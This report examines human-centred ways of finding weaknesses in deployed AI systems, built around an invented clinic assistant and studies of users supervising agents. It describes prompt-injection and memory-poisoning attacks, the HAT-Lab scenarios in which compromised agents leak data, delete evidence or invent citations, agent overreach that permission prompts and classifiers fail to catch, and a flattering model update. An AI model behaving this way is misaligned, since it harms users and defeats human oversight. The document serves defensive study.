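# Human-centred methods for finding vulnerabilities in deployed AI systems

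## What counts as a vulnerability in a deployed AI system

A deployed AI system is a model in real use, together with its interface, tools, data, operators and the organisation running it. It can fail because an attacker exploits a flaw in its code or manipulates its model. It can also fail while every technical component works as designed, because a busy employee approves a wrong answer or a customer misreads a screen. Human-centred methods look for both kinds of weakness by studying or involving the people who use the system, run it or are affected by it.

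The established alternative to human-centred methods is technical security testing, in which specialists probe code, models and infrastructure for exploitable flaws. They may try to break in with the owner's permission (a penetration test), search the source code for known kinds of error, or run automated attacks that send a model thousands of hostile inputs. The two approaches overlap, but their practitioners often disagree about what they are looking for.

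### The clinic assistant

The running example is an invented one. A medical clinic has an assistant that reads patients' messages, drafts replies and books appointments, and a nurse approves each action before it takes effect. The assistant is an AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as sending mail or running commands, as well as producing text. Its parts are:

- a language model, which the clinic's software supplier rents from an AI developer;
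- standing instructions from the supplier, which the model receives along with every message;
- software that fetches the message and the relevant pages of the patient's record;
- one tool that sends replies and another that writes to the appointment calendar;
- an approval screen, where the nurse can accept, edit or reject what the assistant proposes;
- a log of the proposals and the nurse's decisions.

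Each request on the approval screen is a permission prompt, which asks a user to approve an agent's action before the action runs. Suppose a patient asks to move a blood test, and the assistant moves it but also proposes to cancel a specialist appointment the patient never mentioned. The proposed cancellation is overreach, an action that goes beyond what the user asked for, and the nurse's job is to catch it.

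The nurse is only one of the stakeholders, the people who use a system, run it or are affected by it. The assistant's bookings fill the doctors' diaries. Receptionists take the calls when a booking goes wrong, and a practice manager decides how many messages one nurse must clear in a shift. The supplier's engineers maintain the software. Patients who write in are users of a sort, though they may not know that a machine reads their messages first. A patient who prefers to telephone, and finds that the assistant has already given away the early appointments, is an indirect stakeholder, someone who is affected by the system but never uses it. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, make the same point about software that helps physicians take notes, which also affects patients, families, insurers and hospital administrators.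 Finally, there are outsiders who want to read the clinic's records.

### How security engineers use the word

Security engineers keep a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), that gives each disclosed vulnerability an identifier so that everyone discussing it knows they mean the same one. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, causing damage to confidentiality (secrets leak), integrity (data changes without authority) or availability (the system stops working). The definition also covers conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. A behaviour with no security impact should not get an identifier.

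AI systems can have vulnerabilities in this sense, and the best-known kind is prompt injection. In this attack, an AI system follows instructions contained in text it reads. Someone posing as a patient might send the clinic a message telling the assistant to attach another patient's test results to its reply. The model receives the supplier's instructions and the stranger's message as one stream of text, and has no reliable way to tell which parts it should follow. Microsoft (2025) lists the theft of users' sensitive data among the most widely demonstrated effects of such attacks.

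A leaked test result is clearly a breach of confidentiality, and the CVE rules forbid deciding whether to issue an identifier solely on the basis that the technology is AI. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes a 2026 case in which the security firm Varonis found a chain of flaws that let attackers extract sensitive data from Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The attack used malicious links and false entries planted in the assistant's memory. Microsoft fixed the flaws on its own servers, and the chain has a CVE identifier like other software flaws.

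Other definitions within security are looser. The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, collects more than a dozen definitions from the agency's documents. Several cover weaknesses in security procedures and internal controls as well as in the system itself, and several include weaknesses that someone could trigger by accident. The widest is "the inability to withstand adversity". NIST's vulnerability database uses a narrow CVE definition, quoted on its *Vulnerabilities* page, that limits the term to weaknesses in "computational logic", which engineers typically fix by changing code. A nurse who has stopped reading the drafts would count as a vulnerability under the definitions that mention internal controls, since the approval step is one, but not under the database's definition.

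### Harm without an attacker

The wider sense of "vulnerability" comes from people who study technology and its users as a single system. Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth coined "socio-technical" in 1951 to describe how workers interact with technological systems in industry (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025, *Reality Check*). On this view, a vulnerability is a shortcoming anywhere in the application or its surroundings that can turn into a hazard, which is a state of the system that can lead to a loss under unfavourable conditions. For example, forty unread messages waiting for one nurse on a Friday afternoon are a hazard, and they can lead to a loss if one of them mentions chest pain.

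Two Dutch banks provide real cases from late 2021 and early 2022. The first used machine learning to sort alerts about possible money laundering. Its analysts found the data scientists' descriptions of the factors behind each alert so technical that they wrote their own translation document. The bank launched a later model without testing it in the analysts' case-management software, and some alerts arrived with no transactions attached. The bank wanted fewer false alarms because they wasted analysts' time, but nobody involved raised it as a problem that each one also meant investigating an innocent customer.

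The second bank used a model to choose which customers should receive emails about investing. An analyst checked the selection before the emails went out, and colleagues regarded this check as a safeguard. But the model's output was a list of customer numbers, so the analyst could not see why it had picked anyone. The check was much weaker than the people relying on it believed, even though there was no attacker and nothing had broken.

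One classification, drawn from the literature on machine learning and system safety, sorts such weaknesses into eight categories: mistaken specification, machine error and bias, misinterpretation by users, changes in behaviour that the system itself provokes, users adapting the tool to their own purposes, change over time, effects further downstream, and unclear accountability. Several of these cannot be found by examining only the model. If patients at the clinic learn that the word "urgent" gets an earlier appointment, more of them will write it, and the assistant will become worse at spotting real urgency even though its code has not changed. Schwartz and colleagues think the biggest weakness of benchmarks, the fixed test sets developers use to compare models, is probably that they cannot account for how people interpret and act on an AI system's output.

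### The case against widening the word

Some security practitioners prefer to separate security vulnerabilities from safety hazards. In *Building Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues (2024), writing from the software company Red Hat, argue that a vulnerability is present from the moment someone writes it into the software or model, and calls for a rapid response once found. A safety hazard may appear years later, as a society's idea of acceptable output shifts. The two also require different expertise, since security teams know cryptography and network defence, whereas judging harmful output takes skills more common among social media moderators. A handful of engineers can resolve a vulnerability, but a hazard may need ethicists, policymakers and the public.

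Companies that run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, have drawn similar lines. Microsoft set up its Copilot bounty to find technical vulnerabilities with a direct and demonstrable impact on customers' security. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google's 2025 scheme excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own content rules. Google said a reward programme is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues" and asked users to report those through its products instead. Google had earlier planned research grants on jailbreaks, partly to work out how to assess them objectively, classify their impact and remove duplicates, according to its post *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*.

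The worry is largely about sorting reports, and there it is justified. An engineer who receives a report needs to reproduce the problem, rate it, find its owner and close it with a fix. Each of those steps is hard with a report such as "The nurse has too many messages", and a queue full of such reports would slow the repair of the leaking record. The argument from timing is weaker, because under the CVE rules "sociotechnical and other changes over time" can create new vulnerabilities, as when faster computers made old encryption insecure. Sidhpurwala and colleagues also concede that prompt injection falls on both sides of their line, since the same attack can expose personal data and produce toxic text. They recommend two parallel, cooperating processes within one risk-management programme.

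In March 2026, OpenAI opened a second bounty, for safety and abuse problems "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability" (OpenAI, 2026). The teams running the two bounties can pass reports to each other. The second bounty still judges reports by engineering standards. A prompt injection must work at least half the time, and problems outside the listed categories may earn a reward if they lead directly to user harm and have discrete steps that would fix them.

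Narrow definitions also leave people with nowhere to report some findings. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting problems with AI. Four accepted only vulnerabilities, while the three broadest incident databases accepted hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents of every kind. A nurse who noticed that the approval screen hides cancelled appointments would have found a real problem, but quite possibly could not report it to those four systems.

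Using the word "flaw" instead might help. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes a process for disclosing "flaws" in machine-learning models, based on the security custom of telling the vendor first and allowing time for a repair before publishing. Longpre and colleagues use "flaw" as their broadest term. They define "hazard" and "vulnerability" identically, as "a set of conditions that may lead to an incident", but safety engineers use the first word and security professionals the second. Much of the disagreement is therefore about professional vocabulary. The broad sense of "vulnerability" is the useful one for human-centred work. It means a weakness in a deployed system, technical or human, through which an attacker, a mistake or ordinary use can cause harm. The narrower sense can be called a "security vulnerability" where the difference matters.

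### Where weaknesses sit

A definition this broad is only manageable if one also records where each weakness lies. The clinic assistant has six layers.

| Layer | In the clinic | An example of a weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The rented language model | It follows instructions hidden in a patient's message |
| Surrounding software | Standing instructions, record lookup, tools, log | The lookup can open any patient's record, whoever wrote the message |
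| Interface | The approval screen | It shows the new booking but not the one it replaces |
| Human supervisor | The nurse | After hundreds of harmless requests, the nurse approves without reading (approval fatigue) |
| Organisation | The clinic and its supplier | The manager sets a target for messages cleared per hour |
| People affected | Patients, families, carers | Patients assume a clinician has seen their message and delay calling for help |

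Serious harm often requires several layers to fail together. For the stranger's message to succeed, the model has to follow it, the lookup has to open the wrong record, and the approval screen has to make the attachment look unremarkable. Then the nurse has to press "accept", which is more likely with an hourly target to meet. A technical tester would probably find the first two weaknesses and might stop there. But restricting the lookup, redesigning the screen or dropping the target could each have prevented the leak, and the practice manager, who would have to decide to drop the target, may never see a security report.

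### Where the methods come from

The oldest source of human-centred methods is the study of people operating machines. Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, writes that organisations improved performance mainly by selecting and training operators to suit the machine until the Second World War, after which designers began to suit the machine to the operator. Human-centred design grew out of this change. Ziems and colleagues list its principles as starting from real people and their needs, solving the core problem, treating everything as part of an interconnected system, and building and revising prototypes. Its basic techniques are watching people use a system and testing whether they can use it safely.

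Researchers applied those techniques to security in the late 1990s. In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999), Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar gave people 90 minutes to sign and encrypt a message with PGP 5.0, an email encryption program with sound cryptography and a graphical interface, and most failed. In *Users Are Not the Enemy*, published the same year, Anne Adams and Angela Sasse argued that employees bypass password rules largely because the rules fit badly with their work. Both papers attributed these problems to design rather than careless users, which is still the field's working assumption.

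Value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and others developed from the 1990s, widened attention from users to everyone a system affects. Schwartz and colleagues list its three parts as conceptual, empirical and technical. For the clinic, the conceptual part would be to identify whose interests are at stake and where they conflict, such as a patient's privacy and a carer's need to know. The empirical part would be to study what patients and nurses actually do, and the technical part would be to examine how the software helps or harms those interests. The user audit, in which people who use a system or are affected by it investigate its behaviour, belongs to the same tradition of involving people outside the development team.

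Safety engineering contributed the idea of a hazard and methods such as STPA, which looks for unsafe interactions among working parts. It has also long required a fresh review of the whole operation after a significant change to an automatic function, because a new version can pass every technical test and still disrupt the work around it. Safety and business management both contributed risk frameworks, which are fixed procedures for identifying, rating, treating and monitoring risks.

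Human-centred work has adapted two more tools from security. A threat model is a structured account of who might misuse or attack a system, what they want, what they can do and what they would target. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail so that its weaknesses can be fixed. Security specialists usually do this work themselves, but the human-centred versions bring in people who know the setting, such as a receptionist who remembers which callers have pretended to be a patient's relative.

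## Observing how people use the system

Watching people use a system can reveal problems that testing the model alone misses. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes chatbots that identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in the lab. When volunteers asked them for medical help, the chatbots gave worse results than a Google search because of how the volunteers asked their questions.

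### The design cycle

In user-centred design, a team repeatedly studies the context of use (who does the work, where and under what pressure), states what the users need, builds or changes the design, and evaluates it with users. Designers mostly use this cycle to make products easier to use, but it is also a way to find weaknesses, because the team must keep checking its assumptions against what people do.

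At the clinic, a researcher who sits beside the nurse for a few days might learn that the nurse clears messages between phone calls, with the approval screen squeezed into half a monitor. The team should state the resulting need precisely enough to test, for example "before approving, the nurse can tell which existing appointments will change". If the supplier then moves cancellations to the top of the screen, the team can evaluate the change by having several nurses work through a batch of messages that includes a few planted cancellations no patient requested. The nurses may catch more of these than before, but a second round may still show that they now read only the top line.

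Barletta, Calvano and colleagues adapt the human-centred design cycle to security in *Assessing Usability and Cybersecurity of AI Systems through the Human-Centered Design*. They propose ranking security requirements by threat analysis as well as user feedback, and training and supporting users after release. They describe the approach as theoretical so far, so it is a plausible plan but not yet evidence that the cycle finds security flaws.

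Skipping the study of context saves time only at first. In *Scenario 4*, an example from the Australian government for its agencies, a small technical team builds a chatbot without consulting citizens or frontline staff. The pilot shows that the chatbot cannot recognise diverse accents and is hard to use for people with little digital experience. The pilot finds these problems before the public uses the chatbot, but a few early conversations with those people could have revealed them before the team built it.

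### Four ways to observe

Researchers have four common ways of collecting the evidence, and each suits different weaknesses.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | A weakness it could reveal at the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field observation | Users doing their real work in its usual place | Notes and timings, including workarounds | Nurses save up drafts and approve them all at the end of a shift |
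| Interviews | Open questions to users about their work | Their goals, worries and beliefs about the system | A nurse believes the assistant checks for drug allergies, which it does not |
| Think-aloud test | A few users, a set task, and a prototype or working system | A spoken commentary and a list of errors | A nurse takes "rescheduled" to mean that every other appointment stays |
| Log analysis | Records of proposals, decisions and times | Rates and patterns across all users | On Friday afternoons, half of approvals take under two seconds |

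Field observation can reveal habits so routine that nobody would think to mention them, but it is slow, and people may work more carefully when a stranger is watching. Interviews can cover events that an observer is unlikely to see, such as a near miss last winter. However, people describe what they believe they do, and nurses who have stopped reading the system's drafts may say they read them because they believe they still do.

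In a think-aloud test, the researcher sets a task, asks the user to say what they are looking at and, most usefully, what they expect to happen, and then keeps quiet. The psychologist Donald Norman distinguished a "gulf of execution", where users cannot work out how to do something, from a "gulf of evaluation", where they cannot tell what the system has done. Ziems and colleagues treat both as foundations for designing with language models. The gulf of evaluation is more dangerous for security, because a user can cancel the wrong appointment and still finish the task satisfied. But talking slows people down and keeps them alert, so think-aloud tests are bad at reproducing approval fatigue.

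Log analysis covers every user, so it can catch rare cases that a few test sessions would miss, but logs don't record why people act as they do. A two-second approval could come from a nurse who has stopped reading or from a message that took only two seconds to read. Usage data can also make a failure look like a success. OpenAI withdrew a 2025 update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users, although users had seemed to like the update in trials. It therefore makes sense to use logs to find unusual behaviour, and then to watch the users involved or ask them about it.

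### How many users a test needs

Suppose that a problem affects a share *p* of users. A randomly chosen user has a probability of 1 − *p* of getting through the test without meeting it. If the team picks *n* users independently, the probability that none of them meets it is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the probability that at least one does is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, found that a model of this kind fitted the results of 11 studies. Nielsen (2000), in *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users*, put the typical share at 31%, averaged over many projects, and concluded that a team should run many small tests with no more than five people in each. The arithmetic shows both why that advice became popular and where it stops working:

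- With *p* = 0.31 and five users, the probability is 1 − 0.69^5, or 84%.
- With *p* = 0.01 and five users, it is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5%.
- To have a 95% chance of seeing a problem with *p* = 0.01, the team needs 0.99^*n* to be no more than 0.05. That takes 299 users.

The formula is also useful in reverse. If five users finish without trouble, the team can be 95% confident only that a given problem affects fewer than about 45% of users, which is weak assurance for a medical system. At a clinic with 8,000 patients, a problem that affects 1% of them would affect 80 people. The formula also ignores severity, which could range from a moment's confusion to a missed cancer appointment.

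Using one average for *p* overestimates the share of problems that a test will find. If half of a system's problems each affect 60% of users and the other half each affect 2%, the average is 31%, as in Nielsen's figure. Five users would find about 99% of the common problems but only 10% of the rare ones. That is 54% overall, compared with the 84% predicted from the average. Results also depend on which users take part. In one experiment with random sets of five participants, some sets found 99% of the problems and others only 55%. Every set of ten found at least 80%, and every set of twenty found at least 95%.

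*Why and when five test users aren't enough* re-examines its authors' test data and finds that the formula holds for simple counts of problems, but can mislead badly once one considers their frequency and severity. MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* gives a fair reading of the rule, which is that five users reveal about 85% of the problems that affect more than a third of people, and just a few of the less obvious ones. If the users or the tasks change, the count starts again. For an AI system, it should arguably also start again when the supplier replaces the model, since the same nurse doing the same task will then see different drafts.

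Small tests are still useful for improving a design. Testing with five users, fixing the problems that appear and then testing with five more is a sensible approach. But if five people use a system without running into problems, that is not evidence that it is safe.

### Why the formula fails for attackers

The derivation assumes that test participants are a random sample of the system's future users. This assumption fails for attackers, because they choose their inputs.

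Suppose a particular hidden instruction makes the clinic assistant attach another patient's results, and one patient in ten million would type it by accident. A test would need about 30 million ordinary patients for a 95% chance of seeing the leak. An attacker needs only one message that works, and can write it deliberately, change the wording after each failure, and reuse a successful version or pass it on to others. The attacker's chance of success therefore depends on skill, effort and the number of attempts the system allows, and hardly at all on the share of ordinary users who would trigger the flaw by accident.

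Recruiting more test users therefore will not protect a system against prompt injection. The team has to reason about what an attacker would try. Microsoft's *Think Like an Ethical Design Hacker* gives designers questions to help with this, including how an attacker might turn an ordinary request such as "summarize my emails" into a harmful one.

Sampling still works for one part of such an attack, the nurse's response, because the attacker chooses the message but usually not which nurse is on duty. A team can plant a malicious draft and count how many nurses approve it, as researchers do in controlled experiments on how well people supervise agents.

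### The Thai eye clinics

The best-known field study of a medical AI system took place in Thailand, where Google tested a model for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels that can cause blindness if it isn't caught early. Thailand had around 4.5 million patients and 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. The model could identify signs of the disease with over 90% accuracy and, in principle, produce a result within ten minutes.

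*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) examines what happened when nurses used an AI system for eye screening. The researchers visited 11 clinics regularly over eight months to observe screenings and interview the nurses, while a parallel study measured the model's accuracy.

The model rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to refuse poor ones, which is a reasonable safety measure. But nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. A rejection meant the patient had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Some nurses lost time retaking or editing pictures. The system also had to upload each image over connections that were slow at several clinics. One nurse said patients had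 been waiting since 6 a.m. and the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes the first repair, which changed the study's rules but not the model. Eye specialists reviewed each rejected image alongside the patient's medical records, instead of the clinic referring the patient automatically. That spared some people an unnecessary journey and a day off work. The interviews also revealed a use for the system that an accuracy test would be unlikely to reveal. Several nurses felt that doctors dismissed their readings of the images ("They don't believe us," one said), and hoped to use the model's results as proof.

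Google could have learned the rejection rate by testing the model alone on photographs from these clinics, though it would first have needed to know that the clinics' photographs were different. Such a test would not have revealed the queue at 6 a.m. or the cost of a second trip. Accuracy figures can also leave out the rejections, because researchers often calculate them only from the images that the model graded.

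A study of eleven clinics, conducted partly by the developer's own staff, cannot show how common these problems are elsewhere. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), a parallel accuracy study published later, covered 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary-care sites. The system caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for retina specialists who checked the same images, and had almost the same rate of false alarms. The laboratory result therefore held in the clinics, at least for accuracy.

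The rejected images remained a problem. By 2025 the system had screened more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked a random sample of 4,537 images from 45 sites. Every patient with severe disease whose image was gradable got a referral. But the system classed 20.9% of images as ungradable, compared with 13.1% for human graders, and 32.5% for patients over 60. The developers had chosen a strict threshold to protect the accuracy of the diagnosis, and Brant and colleagues note that each institution could in principle set its own. Setting the threshold means weighing more reliable diagnoses against more wasted journeys, which requires evidence about patients' lives as well as about images.

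Google has since licensed the model to partners in India and Thailand who aim to deliver 6 million screenings over ten years, according to Google's *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings*. Researchers elsewhere have begun to test the whole process from photograph to treatment. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs* describes a trial in Tanzania that assigned 2,378 people to either standard screening or screening with an AI system. Among those who needed a specialist, 35.9% of the AI group attended within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of the standard group. The AI group got their results at once and discussed them face to face with a health worker, while the standard group heard by phone weeks later. Much of the benefit may have come from the conversation that the faster result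 made possible.

### Conversations that people published by mistake

Meta released a standalone app for its Meta AI chatbot in late April 2025. The app had a public "Discover" feed of users' conversations, and by June journalists were finding material there that users were unlikely to have published knowingly. SiliconANGLE's *Users of new Meta AI app unknowingly make chatbot logs public* (2025) gives home addresses and information about court cases as examples. Some users seemed to think the Share button saved a chat privately, according to Android Authority's *Meta AI’s public feed is a gold mine of accidental oversharing* (2025).

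Meta said that chats were private by default and reached the feed only if the user chose to share them, according to the technology news site DIGIT. That was true, so ordinary security testing would have passed the feature. Malwarebytes makes this point in the title of its article *Your Meta AI chats might be public, and it's not a bug* (2025). Testing the model would also have missed the problem, because the exposure had nothing to do with the quality of its answers. The weakness was a gulf of evaluation, a gap between what the button did and what people thought it did.

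A think-aloud test of the sharing screen might well have found the problem, by asking each user who would be able to read the chat afterwards. How many users the test would have needed depends on how many people misread the button, which outsiders do not know. If a third of those who pressed it did, five test users would probably have been enough. If one in a hundred did, a test with five users would almost certainly have missed the problem, yet a million people sharing chats would have produced 10,000 accidental publications. Counting shares in the app's logs would not have helped, because accidental and deliberate shares look the same there, so someone had to read the feed.

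The Mozilla Foundation's *Meta* (2025), a petition, asked the company for clearer wording at the moment of sharing, the phone's standard sharing menu in place of an unfamiliar one, and notices to people who had already published a chat. All of these are changes to the interface. In January 2025, Meta had patched a more conventional flaw, TechCrunch reported that July. Microsoft recounts that an attacker could alter the identification numbers of prompts to read other users' prompts and the chatbot's responses. A technical tester can find that kind of flaw without meeting a user. Both weaknesses exposed private conversations, but fixing the access controls would not have stopped users from publishing their own chats.

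In July 2025, ChatGPT had a problem similar to the Discover feed's. Users who created a link to a conversation could tick a box that let search engines find it, and Fast Company reported that thousands of these conversations were appearing in Google's results, some with intimate details. OpenAI removed the option almost immediately, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the option gave people too many opportunities to share things by accident. This case weakens the designers' usual defence more, because these users had ticked a box with an explanation beside it. Some may have wanted an audience, but others had probably agreed without picturing the consequences. To learn that in advance, OpenAI would have had to ask people what they thought the box would do.

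## Testing whether users catch an AI agent's harmful actions

A permission prompt protects a system only if the person answering it rejects the harmful requests. Researchers test this by giving people a realistic task, making the agent do something harmful or unrequested during it, and counting how often people stop the agent. At the clinic, researchers would plant a malicious draft among a nurse's ordinary ones.

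The researchers also need to count how many harmless drafts the nurses rejected, because a nurse who rejected every draft would catch the planted one too. They have to hide the purpose of the test, since people who expect an attack will look for one, and explain the deception afterwards. They must also decide what counts as catching an action. Pressing "reject" is the clearest sign. Asking people later whether they noticed anything odd is easier, but gives weaker evidence of what they would have done.

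### HAT-Lab

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026, *Are You Sure?*) built HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), a test platform where people work with agents that the researchers have secretly compromised. They recruited 303 participants through Prolific, a website for finding research volunteers. Just over half used AI every day, and 39% worked in IT or other technical jobs. Each participant spent about 40 minutes on three of nine scenarios.

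Every scenario breaks one of three "trust boundaries", or assumptions users make about an agent: that it reads authentic information (perception), that it remembers accurately and keeps tasks separate (memory), and that its tools do what they appear to do (action).

| Boundary | Task | What the compromised agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Write cover letters | Follows hidden text in a job advert and spells "University" as "Universität" |
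| Perception | Choose a job candidate | Follows invisible text in a CV and inflates the candidate's qualifications |
| Perception | Write a medical report | Gives a dangerously high depression score to a patient who is not severely depressed |
| Perception | Assess a candidate's code | Misjudges the code because of a comment hidden in it |
| Perception | Answer a question from the web | Turns off its own search tool and invents citations |
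| Memory | Suggest a software package | Recommends a malicious package from a planted guide |
| Memory | Book a medical appointment, then a flight | Copies the user's heart surgery into the flight booking |
| Memory | Answer emails | Sends personal information to an attacker and deletes the evidence |
| Action | Compare ways to travel | Adds $10 to one company's fare |

Li and colleagues also compared three warnings, showing each participant only one. The first was a disclaimer at the start of the session. The second was a small reminder beside every response from the agent. The third was an alert that appeared when the agent's output looked suspicious, and participants had to acknowledge it before continuing.

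The study's two best-known figures both come from the group that saw only the disclaimer. When asked whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable", participants answered "yes" or "unsure" 8.6% of the time. They also described the attack correctly 2.7% of the time. The 8.6% figure measures a vague sense that something was wrong and could include people puzzled by something harmless, while the 2.7% figure counts only those who understood what happened. Neither figure measures how often participants stopped the agent.

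These percentages seem to be shares of tasks, although the paper presents them as shares of participants. Of the 303 participants, 85 (28%) noticed something at least once, which would be impossible if the percentages were shares of participants, because no group's rate was above 25%. The paper also gives the group sizes as 101, 103 and 99 in its description of the method but as 183, 60 and 60 in its results. The percentages fit the second set. If the second set is right, the groups were far from equal, and the comparison between warnings is less reliable than the paper suggests.

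The low rates are also hard to attribute to inattention. Participants could spot "Universität" by reading the letter, but they could detect the extra $10 in the fare comparison only by separately checking the other company's price. Because every task contained an attack, the study cannot show how often people would have reported something odd about an honest agent.

### Why people missed the attacks

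From participants' comments, Li and colleagues identified six patterns of thinking that lead people to miss attacks:

- **Task-focused tunnelling:** people concentrate so hard on finishing the job that they have no attention left for security.
- **Partial verification:** they check the first few results, and trust the rest if those look right.
- **Utility override:** they accept a known risk because the agent is so useful.
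- **Transparency preference:** they take a warning as a sign that the system is well made, and trust it more.
- **Algorithmic adherence:** they assume that an agent that performs well must also be safe.
- **Vigilance degradation:** they check less after a run of good experiences.

All six patterns are plausible at the clinic. For example, a nurse who checks the first five drafts of the morning and then approves the rest shows partial verification. Li and colleagues propose that the patterns reinforce one another, starting when people discover how useful the agent is and ending when they give up their own judgement. That sequence is a hypothesis, since each participant used the agents for well under an hour and nobody followed them over weeks.

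The 76% of participants who said before the tasks that they often checked AI output noticed attacks about as often as the others (8.3% and 8.2%). Judgements made during the task were more closely related to detection. When participants found the agent's output inconsistent with what they expected, they reported something unusual 24% of the time, compared with 7% otherwise. This relationship is partly circular, because noticing something odd is one reason to call the output inconsistent.

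Li and colleagues also describe an "expert's paradox", in which technical professionals were worse than other users at noticing harmful actions. In the disclaimer group the gap was small, at 6.8% for technical professionals and 9.6% for other users. In the software-package task, technical professionals noticed nothing, while other users noticed something 8.1% of the time. The researchers' explanation is that experts judge the quality of what an agent produces and forget to ask how the agent produced it. They may be right, but the study gave the coding tasks mainly to people with relevant backgrounds, which makes the comparison less reliable. It is safer to conclude only that technical knowledge did not protect people.

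### Which warnings worked

Only 24% of people shown the opening disclaimer remembered seeing it. Participants noticed something unusual in 8.6% of tasks with the disclaimer, 20% with the constant reminder and 25% with the interrupting alert. Correct descriptions of the attack rose from 2.7% with the disclaimer to 17.2% with the alert.

The alert helped much more in tasks where checking was easy. The share of people who noticed something rose from 6.3% with the disclaimer to 40% with the alert in the cover-letter task, and from 9.8% to 50% in the web-search task. It rose only from 7.9% to 15% in the travel task and from 9.3% to 15% in the email task. Each alert figure is probably based on about 20 people, so the exact sizes of the increases are uncertain. But the pattern makes sense, because someone who stops to check an itinerary still needs a way to find out whether it is right.

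Participants who saw the reminder or the alert but missed the attack often trusted agents more afterwards. One said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". This is a good reason to measure what people do after a warning as well as whether they like it. Among those who noticed an attack after seeing the reminder or the alert, over 90% said they would be more careful in future. Li and colleagues suggest using HAT-Lab for training, but they did not test whether these participants became more careful.

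### People compared with a classifier

A much larger experiment measured what people approved. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked users to approve commands before running them. Its newer "auto mode" passes the decision to a classifier, an AI model that blocks commands it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid testers, whom the company hired through a research vendor.

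The testers worked on coding tasks in a special environment. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. The testers rejected 143 of these 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

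Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers rejected six that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, both caught the same 137 commands and missed the same 110. Adding these testers' reviews as a second check would have raised the classifier's catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it had a commercial reason to want this result. It published the figures in a post announcing that auto mode would become the default. The post doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier would block harmless commands. The dangerous commands were also obvious, which probably helped the classifier.

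An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives results for harder cases. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent exceeded what its user wanted. In the cases it missed, it usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic conceded that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully, and the August post still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes.

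Anthropic's data from real use agree with its experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own modes and may have used them for different work. The harm ratings also came from another AI model.

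### What a high approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the August post, up from 93% in the earlier one. Both posts treat these figures as signs of approval fatigue, but a high approval rate isn't enough to show it, because most requests probably deserve approval. If one request in a hundred is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%, only one percentage point less than someone who approves everything without reading. The rise might mean that users have become less careful, or that newer models make fewer requests worth refusing.

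Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. This shows that they are willing to refuse things, but people can reject a plan for many reasons other than spotting a danger. The settings data are more informative. Users start 25% of interactive sessions with permission checks off, and 62% of users have at some point turned off checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

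Changes in the same person's behaviour over time are better evidence than a single rate. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) covers 11,429 reviews of agent-written code by 400 repeat reviewers. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines. The proposed changes did not get smaller, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers seem to have become less demanding towards agents in particular. Some of that could be justified trust, which the study cannot rule out because nobody planted errors to see whether the reviewers would still catch them.

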